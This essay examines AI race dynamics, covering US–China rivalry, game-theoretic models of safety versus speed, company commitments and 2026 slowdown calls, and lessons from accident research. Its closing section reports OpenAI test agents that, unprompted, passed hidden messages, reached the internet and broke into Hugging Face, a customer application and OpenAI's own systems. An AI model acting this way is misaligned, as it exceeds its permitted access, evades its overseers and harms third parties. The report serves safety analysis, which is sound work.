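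McInerney (2024), in *Yellow Techno-Peril*, makes a related criticism of talk about an AI arms race, which she connects to anti-Chinese racial rhetoric. Such rhetoric can affect the two-state game, because an official who believes that Chinese leaders are aggressive by nature will put the chance of Chinese restraint near zero, and no signal from Beijing will change that estimate much.

### AI and the fear of a first strike

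Nuclear deterrence relies on second-strike forces, the weapons that would survive an attack and could be used to retaliate. Submarines and mobile missile launchers serve this purpose because they are hard to find. Zwetsloot and Dafoe fear that AI could expose them by combining data from many sensors. An attacker might then destroy these weapons and their command systems.

In a crisis, a government that feared this might use its missiles before it lost them, even if it wanted nothing from its enemy. AI might play no part in the fighting, but it would still have contributed to the war by making restraint look too dangerous. This is one of the clearest structural risks, since replacing an aggressive leader with a frightened one would not remove the pressure to strike first.

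How likely it is depends on how complete the attacker's success would have to be. Suppose a state has 100 mobile missiles and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average five would survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 is about 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰). Even if the attacker's chance rose to 99% per missile, there would still be a 63% chance that at least one survived to hit a city. These figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence, because one break-in to a command network could disable many missiles at once.

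Experts disagree about how vulnerable technology has already made nuclear arsenals. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that accurate missiles and better sensors were making arsenals much easier to destroy. In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), a Foreign Affairs article about AI, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani were more sceptical. They expected that even a very capable AI would struggle to find and destroy every weapon, and that rivals would take countermeasures. The sceptics have the better case on whether a first strike would succeed. But a defensive state may act on a mistaken fear, and it cannot easily check what its rival's AI can find.

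States can reduce this fear. According to Jervis, some American analysts argued around 1960 that both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, because a less vulnerable rival has less reason to shoot first. The same reasoning would favour not tracking a rival's submarines, even if AI made it possible. An official who thinks only about keeping capabilities from bad actors would probably find this advice perverse.

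### What the United States and China are pursuing

The United States says openly that it wants to lead in AI. The White House's AI Action Plan quotes President Trump's goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and the Department of War considers delay a greater risk than imperfect alignment. Many American officials would say they want dominance to be safe. But if Beijing announced the same priorities, few people in Washington would see them as defensive.

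China's published plans focus more on using AI widely. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 sets targets of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. This looks more like industrial policy than a rush to build superintelligence for a decisive advantage. But a country could pursue both, and China's armed forces are also adopting AI.

Official contacts between the US and Chinese governments increased in the autumn of 2026. In September their presidents agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Trump rejected global AI regulation and Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race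 has a new front*, reports that China's official summary mentioned keeping AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed not to let AI act autonomously in major military actions.

These statements are better than nothing, but they are weak signals. Neither side has explained how the military understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a person or a machine approved a strike, so a greedy state could make this promise with little risk of being caught breaking it. Xi's call for cooperation is a weak signal for the same reason, and it would suit a country that was behind in the race and wanted the country ahead to slow down.

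Some recent steps by Chinese companies involve greater sacrifices. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, only 3.6% of which came with a safety report from the developer. Since then, Tencent has published an 81-page report with outside evaluations, Moonshot has reduced the hacking abilities of its latest model, and Alibaba has kept its most powerful model closed. These choices may lose the companies some customers, but they are much weaker evidence of what the Communist Party or the army would do with an advantage in AI.

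In September the Chinese government also added loss of control to its AI safety framework. Thorbecke thinks the party's obsession with control gives it a selfish reason to take this risk seriously. That helps because no one has to trust Chinese goodwill. In the game, if both governments believe that an uncontrolled race could hurt them, each needs less confidence in the other before it will hold back.

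#### The argument about race rhetoric

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, considers the story of a US–China race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper he co-wrote, says that the biggest American technology companies have promoted this story in advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. They have an obvious interest in doing so, since the story gives them a convenient argument against being regulated.

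The two-state game shows how the story could come true. If leaders believe that whoever comes second will be at the winner's mercy, being caught unarmed looks catastrophic, and they will show restraint only if they are almost certain their rival will too. Writers for Lawfare argue that the metaphor is wrong because AI competition has no finish line and knowledge about AI spreads quickly. If they are right, coming second is less terrible than it sounds. Raising the payoff for unmatched restraint from 0 to 1 would lower the required confidence from two-thirds to one-half.

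Others believe that the greatest danger is China itself. The investor Marc Andreessen has written that "the single greatest risk of AI" is that China achieves global dominance and the West does not. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues more carefully in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that China has the clearest path to AI-enabled totalitarianism because it combines advanced AI with an autocratic government that already runs a high-tech surveillance state. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, but the surveillance is real, and it is evidence of how the Chinese Communist Party uses power when nobody can stop it.

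Ó hÉigeartaigh and Amodei are partly answering different questions. China might not be racing for decisive superiority, but its government might still do great harm with such superiority. American policy could also push China into a race it had not planned to enter. The evidence so far supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's doubts about a Chinese sprint better than Andreessen's certainty about one, but it gives no assurance about how China would use a lead.

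#### Why the evidence does not settle it

China's nuclear forces illustrate the difficulty. The Pentagon's 2024 report on China's military estimated that China had more than 600 operational warheads and would have more than 1,000 by 2030. A state that feared losing its ability to retaliate would build more warheads, and so would a state that wanted to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan.

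Jervis met the same problem when he asked, in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (2001), what the superpowers had wanted. He observed that the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss, and that historians need archives to tell which. Even with some archives open, the answer was mixed. The arms race had features of a security dilemma from the mid-1960s, since both governments feared inferiority more than they hoped for gain. But he concluded that the root of the conflict was a clash between social systems. The Soviet Union wanted and expected communism to spread. American leaders would gladly have kept the world as it was but thought this impossible, so they took opportunities to weaken the Soviet Union and behaved much like an expansionist power. Jervis calls this a "deep" security dilemma, because clearing up misunderstandings would not have been enough to end it.

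The present rivalry resembles this more than it resembles either the simple stag hunt or the 1930s. China claims Taiwan and refuses to rule out taking it by force, so it is not a pure security seeker, although its leaders regard the claim as defending their own territory. The United States wants to preserve most of the existing order, but it pursues a technological dominance that would frighten any rival. Either country could be greedy on some issues and not on others. China could be ready to fight for Taiwan and also want to avoid an AI system that nobody controls, and a threat that deters it from attacking Taiwan might ruin an agreement on AI.

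## Whether responsible developers make a race safe

Many people who fear a race to build powerful AI have joined it. They reason that somebody will build it whatever any one company does, so it had better be somebody careful who gets there first. If careful developers drop out, careless ones will take their place. Careful developers who lead can also use part of their lead for safety, for instance by testing a model for six months when the nearest competitor is a year behind.

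The most thoughtful version of the actor framing is that no company can end the race alone, so a responsible one should win it. This works only if the leader is far enough ahead to slow down and is willing to do so, and if its efforts to stay ahead don't make its competitors go faster.

### Competition and caution

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the best-known recent case for careful leaders in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because the formula for building it is so simple. If every company in the democracies stopped, he wrote, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and he saw no way to convince them to stop. He wanted to deny those countries advanced chips, to give democracies a lead of perhaps a few years that they could use to build AI more carefully.

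Amodei wanted industry standards and regulation to govern the race among companies at home, rather than relying on good intentions. He also counted AI companies among those who might abuse powerful AI, since they control the data centres, know the models best and in some cases reach many millions of users. He admitted that this was awkward to say as the head of one. The risk of abuse also complicates the argument, because a company can be very careful about accidents and still be a bad place to concentrate power.

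In *Making the Best of the Most Important Century* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who later joined Anthropic, described a tension between two ways of thinking about AI. People who adopt the "competition" frame care most about who will be making the decisions when AI transforms the world, so they tend to favour moving fast and treating foreign rivals as adversaries. The "caution" frame is mainly about how the change happens, and the worst outcome is a misaligned AI that takes over. This makes avoiding haste a priority and cooperation with rivals more attractive. Karnofsky saw merit in both frames but feared that people would overrate competition by default.

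Supporters of a careful leader hope to address the concerns in both frames by having a responsible developer take the lead first and then use it carefully. Whether this works depends on how much of the lead remains after the developer has defended it.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

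A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. The team's enmity, *e*, is how much it dislikes a rival's success. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by *d*, measured in the units of safety that the trailing team would have to give up to draw level. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the trailing team can win only with a safety level below *s* − *d*. Winning that way is worth almost *s* − *d* to it, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). It will therefore overtake if

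*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*.

A leader that wants to stay ahead can choose a safety level of at most *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is greater than 1. With a lead of 0.2, the results are as follows.

| Enmity (*e*) | The leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

At an enmity of 0.5, a leader could not keep its safety at 0.6. The trailing team could win with safety just under 0.4, which is better for it than the 0.3 it would get by letting the leader win. The leader would then lower its safety to get back in front, and the trailing team would lower its own again. This would continue until the leader reached 0.4 and the trailing team 0.2, because the trailing team would then get 0.2 whether or not it overtook the leader.

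Neither team is a bad actor, since both want to avoid a disaster and the leader takes every precaution the race allows. Replacing the leader with an even more conscientious team would change nothing unless that team was willing to lose the race.

Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but in the two-team case only the trailing team's matters, because both teams stop trimming safety once it gives up. The leader's opinion of its rival matters only if it affects the rival's opinion of the leader. It very likely does, since a company or country that hears itself described as the villain will be more afraid of its accuser winning. Talk of good and bad developers can therefore raise the risk even when the good ones are ahead. Enmity can also be justified, since people who expect a rival's victory to bring permanent dictatorship have good reason to take large risks to prevent it.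 The model shows how large those risks could be.

Quitting the race can be better than leading it. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader expects 0.4 from the race. If it dropped out for good, its rival, with nobody to beat, could take full precautions and would succeed. That outcome is worth 0.5 to the former leader. This result holds only if the rival fears disaster just as much and no third team would take the vacant place. Supporters of the responsible-leader argument deny both conditions, so their case depends largely on how bad the other developers are.

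The lead is partly luck. If the teams' capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1 and everyone can see them, the paper's formula gives an average chance of disaster of 67% for two teams at full enmity and 42% at half enmity. With five teams at full enmity, the chance rises to 83%, because the top two are usually closer in capability.

A race can become more dangerous when teams know more about one another. If two teams at full enmity don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own, the chance of disaster is 50% instead of 67%. However, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that teams compete less if they learn they are far apart, though they may start cutting corners if they learn they are close. Outside inspections of AI companies could therefore reduce or increase the danger, depending on what the inspectors find and whom they tell.

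The weakest assumption in Armstrong and colleagues' model is that safety always slows developers down. Amodei has long hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safe. This can work where customers can see the danger and would suffer from it themselves, as when a bank chooses a chatbot that doesn't leak account numbers. It works less well for a pandemic, because most of the victims would not be customers.

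### When a lead helps

In this model a bigger lead can only make the leader safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe asked when states deploy a technology before learning how to limit its risks, and found a more complicated pattern. An earlier draft, *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), cites a warning that the riskiest time is just after AI makes something new possible, before people have learned to use it safely. A careful leader would use its lead to wait out this "break-in period".

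If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state avoids the risky technology unless it catches up. A longer lead then helps in two ways, because the leader has time to wait and the laggard does not want to take the risk. Between bitter enemies, a lead offers less protection because a capable laggard may take the risk while still behind.

Participants in a laboratory experiment behaved somewhat like the second kind of laggard. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Their appetite for risk did not fully explain their choices. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, so a leader's caution might encourage some caution in return. An idealised game is very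 different from decision-making in a real company, but the result is a reason not to assume that a wide gap makes everyone more cautious.

Safer technology can backfire too. A laggard that accepts up to an 8% chance of an accident would not deploy a system with a 10% chance. If the leader published a method that halved the risk, the laggard would deploy the system, and the risk from its use would rise from zero to 5%. A more desperate laggard would have deployed the system anyway, so the same method would cut the risk from 10% to 5%. Sharing safety research therefore does the most good when it reaches rivals that would deploy dangerous systems regardless, although people are least inclined to help those rivals.

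A leader can also offer its knowledge as part of a deal. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) analysed a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology in exchange for other discoveries from the leader. They found that when being ahead is very valuable, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large. A leader that has spent years trying to get as far ahead as possible may therefore have made the deal harder to reach.

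### More than two companies

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more companies compete, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Above a certain number of companies, they all keep racing even though each can expect to lose more than it gains from reaching AGI.

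Joining a dangerous race can be rational for a company, as a small example shows. Suppose a disaster would cost every company 100, whoever caused it, and being first is worth 30. Two companies are already racing, with an 18% chance of disaster, and a third is deciding whether to join. If it stays out, its expected payoff is −18. If it joins, the chance of disaster rises to 20%, but it gets a one-in-three chance of the prize if there is no disaster. That chance is worth 10, so its expected payoff is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. It therefore joins, even though the race leaves all three companies worse off on average than if nobody had started.

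A founder could therefore sincerely fear AI and want everyone to stop, yet still think it best to keep building. This weakens one common accusation of hypocrisy, but it also weakens the responsible-leader argument, because the founder's sincerity does not reduce the risk.

In the model, if one company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down as well, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. A cautious public project could have a similar effect. Extra resources always bring AGI closer, but they can also lower the risk of disaster when there are few companies, because those companies can put more into safety as well as speed.

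Polborn reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors in an earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In its model, competitors threaten everyone's survival if they push a dangerous activity past an unknown threshold. Extra competitors make the others less reckless, and most of the danger comes from adding the second competitor. Models this simple can't show whether five AI companies are more dangerous than three.

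In his other result, all the competitors end up at the same level of activity, even if they value the prize differently, and only the most reckless one determines which levels can last. A careful company in such a race would behave just like a careless one, so outsiders could not tell them apart by their conduct.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his model, the period lasts 18 months when three companies race, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that sets the same pace for all of them, it lasts 69 months and the chance is 4.1%. If one company adopts the slower pace alone, the others slow down only partly.

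Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also set the strength of competition to whatever would make companies choose the assumed speed. At that speed, another month of delay would cut the total hazard (the monthly risks added together) by 0.083. Companies that were merely impatient, and ignored the harm they did to one another, would accept a month's delay for a cut of only 0.0075. The desire to beat the others has to explain the difference between the two figures. The calculation therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to produce such a race, but not whether it is that strong in reality.

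The comparison between one company's restraint and a common rule is more useful, because it doesn't depend on the 75% figure being right. Gan and the Chicago paper both find that rivals respond to restraint, and they differ mostly in how much to expect from it.

Gan finds that if every company published its discoveries immediately, no company could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the coordinated pace. Real publication is slower and less complete than that. Publishing would also give the discoveries to foreign rivals, and give some to the attackers whom developers try to keep out by vetting their customers. The finding therefore conflicts directly with the advice to keep AI away from malicious actors, because a policy that slows a race can also make misuse easier.

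### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's safety policy is a clear example of a careful company changing course under competition. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to pause training more capable models if its safety measures were not ready for them. It dropped that promise in February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the industry should do. Anthropic would delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense with competitors racing ahead.

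OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 already contained a similar exception. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Such clauses are sensible for any one company, because a company that stops while the others carry on gives up a great deal and may protect nobody. But when several companies have these clauses, the least careful one can set the standard for the rest, much as in Polborn's model. Anthropic's condition has a further weakness in a close race, where each of the top three companies can honestly believe that it isn't clearly in front, so none of them would have to delay.

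The change at Anthropic is strong evidence that competition affects even developers who set out to resist it, but weaker evidence that they had no choice. Anthropic could have kept its promise and accepted the consequences, just as Uber could have kept a second operator in its test cars.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated brake on AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It said all the leading developers would have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed down.

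On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to use those tools yet.

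Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 people had signed the statement by the next day, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. The list had 1,134 entries on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

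The statement is good evidence about the limits of responsible leadership because many of its signatories are the responsible leaders. Some run the companies in question, and they said publicly that they could not be expected to slow down alone. They had commercial reasons to say so, but they would have looked better claiming that a careful leader has plenty of room to slow down.

#### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

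Axios called the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Supporters of racing often describe AI this way. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the payoffs this description assumes, arguing that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, brings smaller benefits than its supporters expect and makes opponents more likely to race. The LessWrong post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* also rejects the "if we don't, they will" argument, and lets readers enter their own estimates of the danger.

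The risk of disaster does determine what kind of game the companies are playing. Suppose two companies would each get 60 from developing AI slowly together. A company that races against a patient rival gets 100 if nothing goes wrong and 0 if there is a disaster. If racing carries a 10% chance of disaster, it is worth 90 on average, so the company races even when it knows the other won't. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and only penalties or a binding rule will stop the company from racing. If the chance of disaster is 50%, racing is worth only 50, and the company would hold back if it could be sure the other would too. Like the security seekers in the two-state game, the companies then lack assurance about each other.

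The signatories' request makes most sense in the second game, because tools that let companies check one another's pace provide assurance but no penalties. Some companies may believe they are in the first game and others the second. One company that thinks disaster is unlikely could then keep all the others racing.

#### Amodei changes his advice

By September, senior people in the industry were talking about slowing down soon. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quoted Pachocki's view that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Pachocki hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards were in place. A few days later, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic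 boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*, 2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. He also warned that large groups of rogue AI agents might be able to seize control of the internet within six months, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*.

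His proposals begin with "embedded evaluators", outside specialists who work inside each AI company and check its safety practices. Democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards, possibly through regulation. Finally, a global effort that included authoritarian countries would probably be necessary, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026).

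Eight months earlier, in January, Amodei had considered a substantial slowdown untenable because authoritarian countries would not join it. In September he still warned that not building AI could leave it in their hands, but he now thought going fast was more dangerous than he had before. In Karnofsky's terms, he had moved from competition towards caution without giving up either frame. His January objection remains sound, since a global slowdown still needs a way to detect cheating. The employees had asked for help with that problem in July.

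Vonk (2026) points out in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* that Anthropic committed only to the first step. It promised outside evaluators a desk, an access badge and a laptop inside the company. They may find dangers that Anthropic's staff have missed or played down, but a company can let inspectors in and still develop at full speed.

*The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed Amodei's call, that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously, and that the White House pushed back. Altman had told OpenAI's staff shortly before the essay appeared that the company was open to slowing down. In the summer one critic had said that Musk would never slow down. Musk's support doesn't prove the critic wrong, since supporting a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out.

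### The charge of self-interest

Critics have long suspected that AI companies' warnings are self-serving. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he did not consider the June proposal genuine and thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. Frightening claims can advertise a product's power, and they can also lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules that protect it from competitors or from stricter rules. Amodei acknowledges in his September essay that people have accused Anthropic of both hype and regulatory capture.

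Some safety rules would favor large companies. If complying with a law costs $50 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion, but half of revenue for one that brings in $100 million. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Anthropic has also called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which is copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Distillation may help malicious actors get around safeguards, but it also helps competitors catch up, so Anthropic would benefit from a crackdown even if it didn't improve safety. The company says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

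The Chicago paper suggests a less sinister kind of self-interest. Companies may want common rules because they could then keep up with competitors without sacrificing safety. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, one of the paper's authors, says that calls for regulation need not come from public-minded restraint. A company's interest can coincide with the public's, just as a factory owner who would like to stop polluting may welcome a law that makes every factory stop.

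Looking at which companies a proposal would burden is a better test than guessing at motives. A limit on the pace of frontier research would restrict the leading companies most, so it is hard to explain as a way of keeping small ones out, though it could still suit a leader that wanted to preserve its lead. Licences with high fixed costs, or restrictions on copying, deserve more suspicion. A company that is sincere about common rules should support a specific bill even when the bill would hurt it.

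### The White House accord

The US government's main response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September. It is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

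The accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model it would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much by going faster. Its audits could make development safer at a given speed, but only to a limited extent. If every company in the model had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety research, instead of the assumed 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. With the same assumptions, it would be 4% if the companies kept to a common pace.

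The companies that had called for a slower pace in the summer accepted an agreement in the autumn that let each of them set its own pace. They may have thought it was the best they could get from an administration that wanted to press ahead. The pace of releases showed little sign of restraint either. By the beginning of December, OpenAI's newest models had beaten the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test. This does not prove that OpenAI ignored its own warnings, since a company can slow its research and still release models it has already trained.

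Outsiders have no good way to tell whether a company has slowed down. Gan measures a company's pace by the share of its computing power that goes into making models more capable, and companies don't routinely publish that figure. Evaluators working inside a company might be able to check it, if the company let them see the accounts and report what they found. Until someone can check, a company that slows down can't convincingly show its competitors that it has, and they have little reason to follow.

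## Accidents inside responsible organisations

Even if there were no competition and only careful companies built AI, they could still have accidents. Several did in 2026 while testing how dangerous their models were. People who study reactors, warships and spacecraft have argued for decades about whether good management can prevent this kind of accident.

### Why Perrow expected accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow believed that some technologies will produce serious accidents however well people run them. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he called such accidents normal because they follow from the design of the system, even if they are rare. He thought they required both complex interaction and tight coupling.

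Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. Coupling is tight when each step follows the last so quickly that nobody can pause the process to work out what is wrong. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since staff usually have time to correct a mistake in the exam dates. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled.

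Perrow's main example was Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down on 28 March 1979. The pumps that sent water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left the valves on their pipes closed after maintenance, and a repair tag hung over one of the lights that would have shown this. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, so the operators thought it had closed. All this took about 13 seconds. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. During that time, the operators cut back the emergency supply because their instruments led them to think the reactor had too much water, and about half the core melted.

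The plant could have withstood any one of these faults. Perrow thought nobody could have foreseen the combination or understood it as it happened.

Perrow also saw no good way to manage such a plant. Because it is complex, staff on the spot must be able to improvise, but because it is tightly coupled, they must also be drilled to obey central rules. He doubted that one organisation could do both. Extra safety devices also add complexity. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of metal that the builders had added for safety came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Perrow wanted the world to give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but thought it could tolerate chemical plants and airliners.

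### Organisations with few accidents

In the 1980s a group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin began studying organisations that ought to have had frequent disasters but didn't. They observed air traffic controllers, a nuclear power station and US aircraft carrier crews. Their article *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) describes young crews with high turnover landing jets on a carrier's moving deck, close to fuel and weapons.

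The crews combined the two styles that Perrow thought incompatible. In quiet periods they followed rank and procedure. When the pace rose, whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. A sailor on the *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in. Officers sent airborne aircraft to land elsewhere until someone found the tool, and the next day they commended the sailor at a ceremony.

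Researchers in this school also stress constant training, backup systems and leaders who put safety ahead of output. But they chose their cases because the organisations were already safe, and navies have more money and fewer competitors than most companies.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two schools against each other using the US nuclear arsenal, which had discipline, money and backup systems and had never had an accidental nuclear explosion. The archives should show few close calls and quick learning from each if the high-reliability school was right, but many close calls, some of them caused by safety systems, if Perrow was right.

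Sagan found many close calls with nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm rang and sent pilots running to nuclear-armed interceptors. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway with his lights flashing.

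In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule Air Base in Greenland. It had been circling there to check that the Soviet Union had not destroyed the base's early-warning radar. If one of its bombs had gone off and destroyed the base, commanders in the United States could have mistaken the explosion for an attack. Sagan also found that officers had reasons to hide or play down incidents, so the military learned less from them than it could have.

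Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. A defender of the high-reliability school can answer that none of these incidents ended in a nuclear explosion, perhaps because other safeguards worked, and nobody can measure how close any of them came. Sagan's approach is still useful for new technologies, because researchers can count near misses before a catastrophe happens.

### Blame, drift and control

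After an accident, people usually look for the person who made the last mistake. The psychologist James Reason, in *Human error: models and management* (2000), called this the person approach and wrote that "blaming individuals is emotionally more satisfying than targeting institutions". He preferred a system approach, which means expecting mistakes and asking why the defences didn't catch them. He compared the defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are mistakes by people on the spot, but others are decisions that managers or designers made years before.

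Those decisions can look reasonable when people make them. The space shuttle Challenger broke up on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. Engineers had first found damage to a seal in 1981. They studied it and judged the risk acceptable, and the shuttle kept coming back safely. With each flight, they came to expect damage that had once alarmed them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who spent years studying the records, called this the normalisation of deviance in her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

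On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer advised against flying in such cold. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the manufacturer's own managers overruled them. Vaughan found that the managers had mostly followed the safety rules, rather than knowingly breaking them to keep to a schedule, as many people believed. She found that years of pressure to launch had shaped what the organisation considered acceptable.

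In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the engineer Nancy Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Every level of a system, from lawmakers to operators, has to impose limits on the level below and check that it keeps to them. Accidents happen when a limit is missing or unenforced, or when the people in charge misunderstand what is going on. They can happen even when every part works as designed. The Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software registered the jolt of its legs unfolding as a landing and shut off the engines, although the legs and the software both did what their designers had specified.

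### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. No human had told them to. OpenAI describes the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and, at greater length, in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
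|---|---|---|
| May | In training, they began leaving each other messages in a shared software service, and some reached the internet | An internal team noticed in late May |
| 27 June | They set off a security alert during a hacking test | On-call staff traced the alert to the test and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Their activity crashed the shared service | Security staff rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and the tests resumed |
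| 8–13 July | They got back online and broke into Hugging Face | They did not detect the break-in |
| 19–21 July | They took control of part of OpenAI's own research system | After a new alert they stopped the tests, traced the break-in to OpenAI's agents and disclosed it |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of source code. They also broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud-computing company, although Modal's own platform remained secure.

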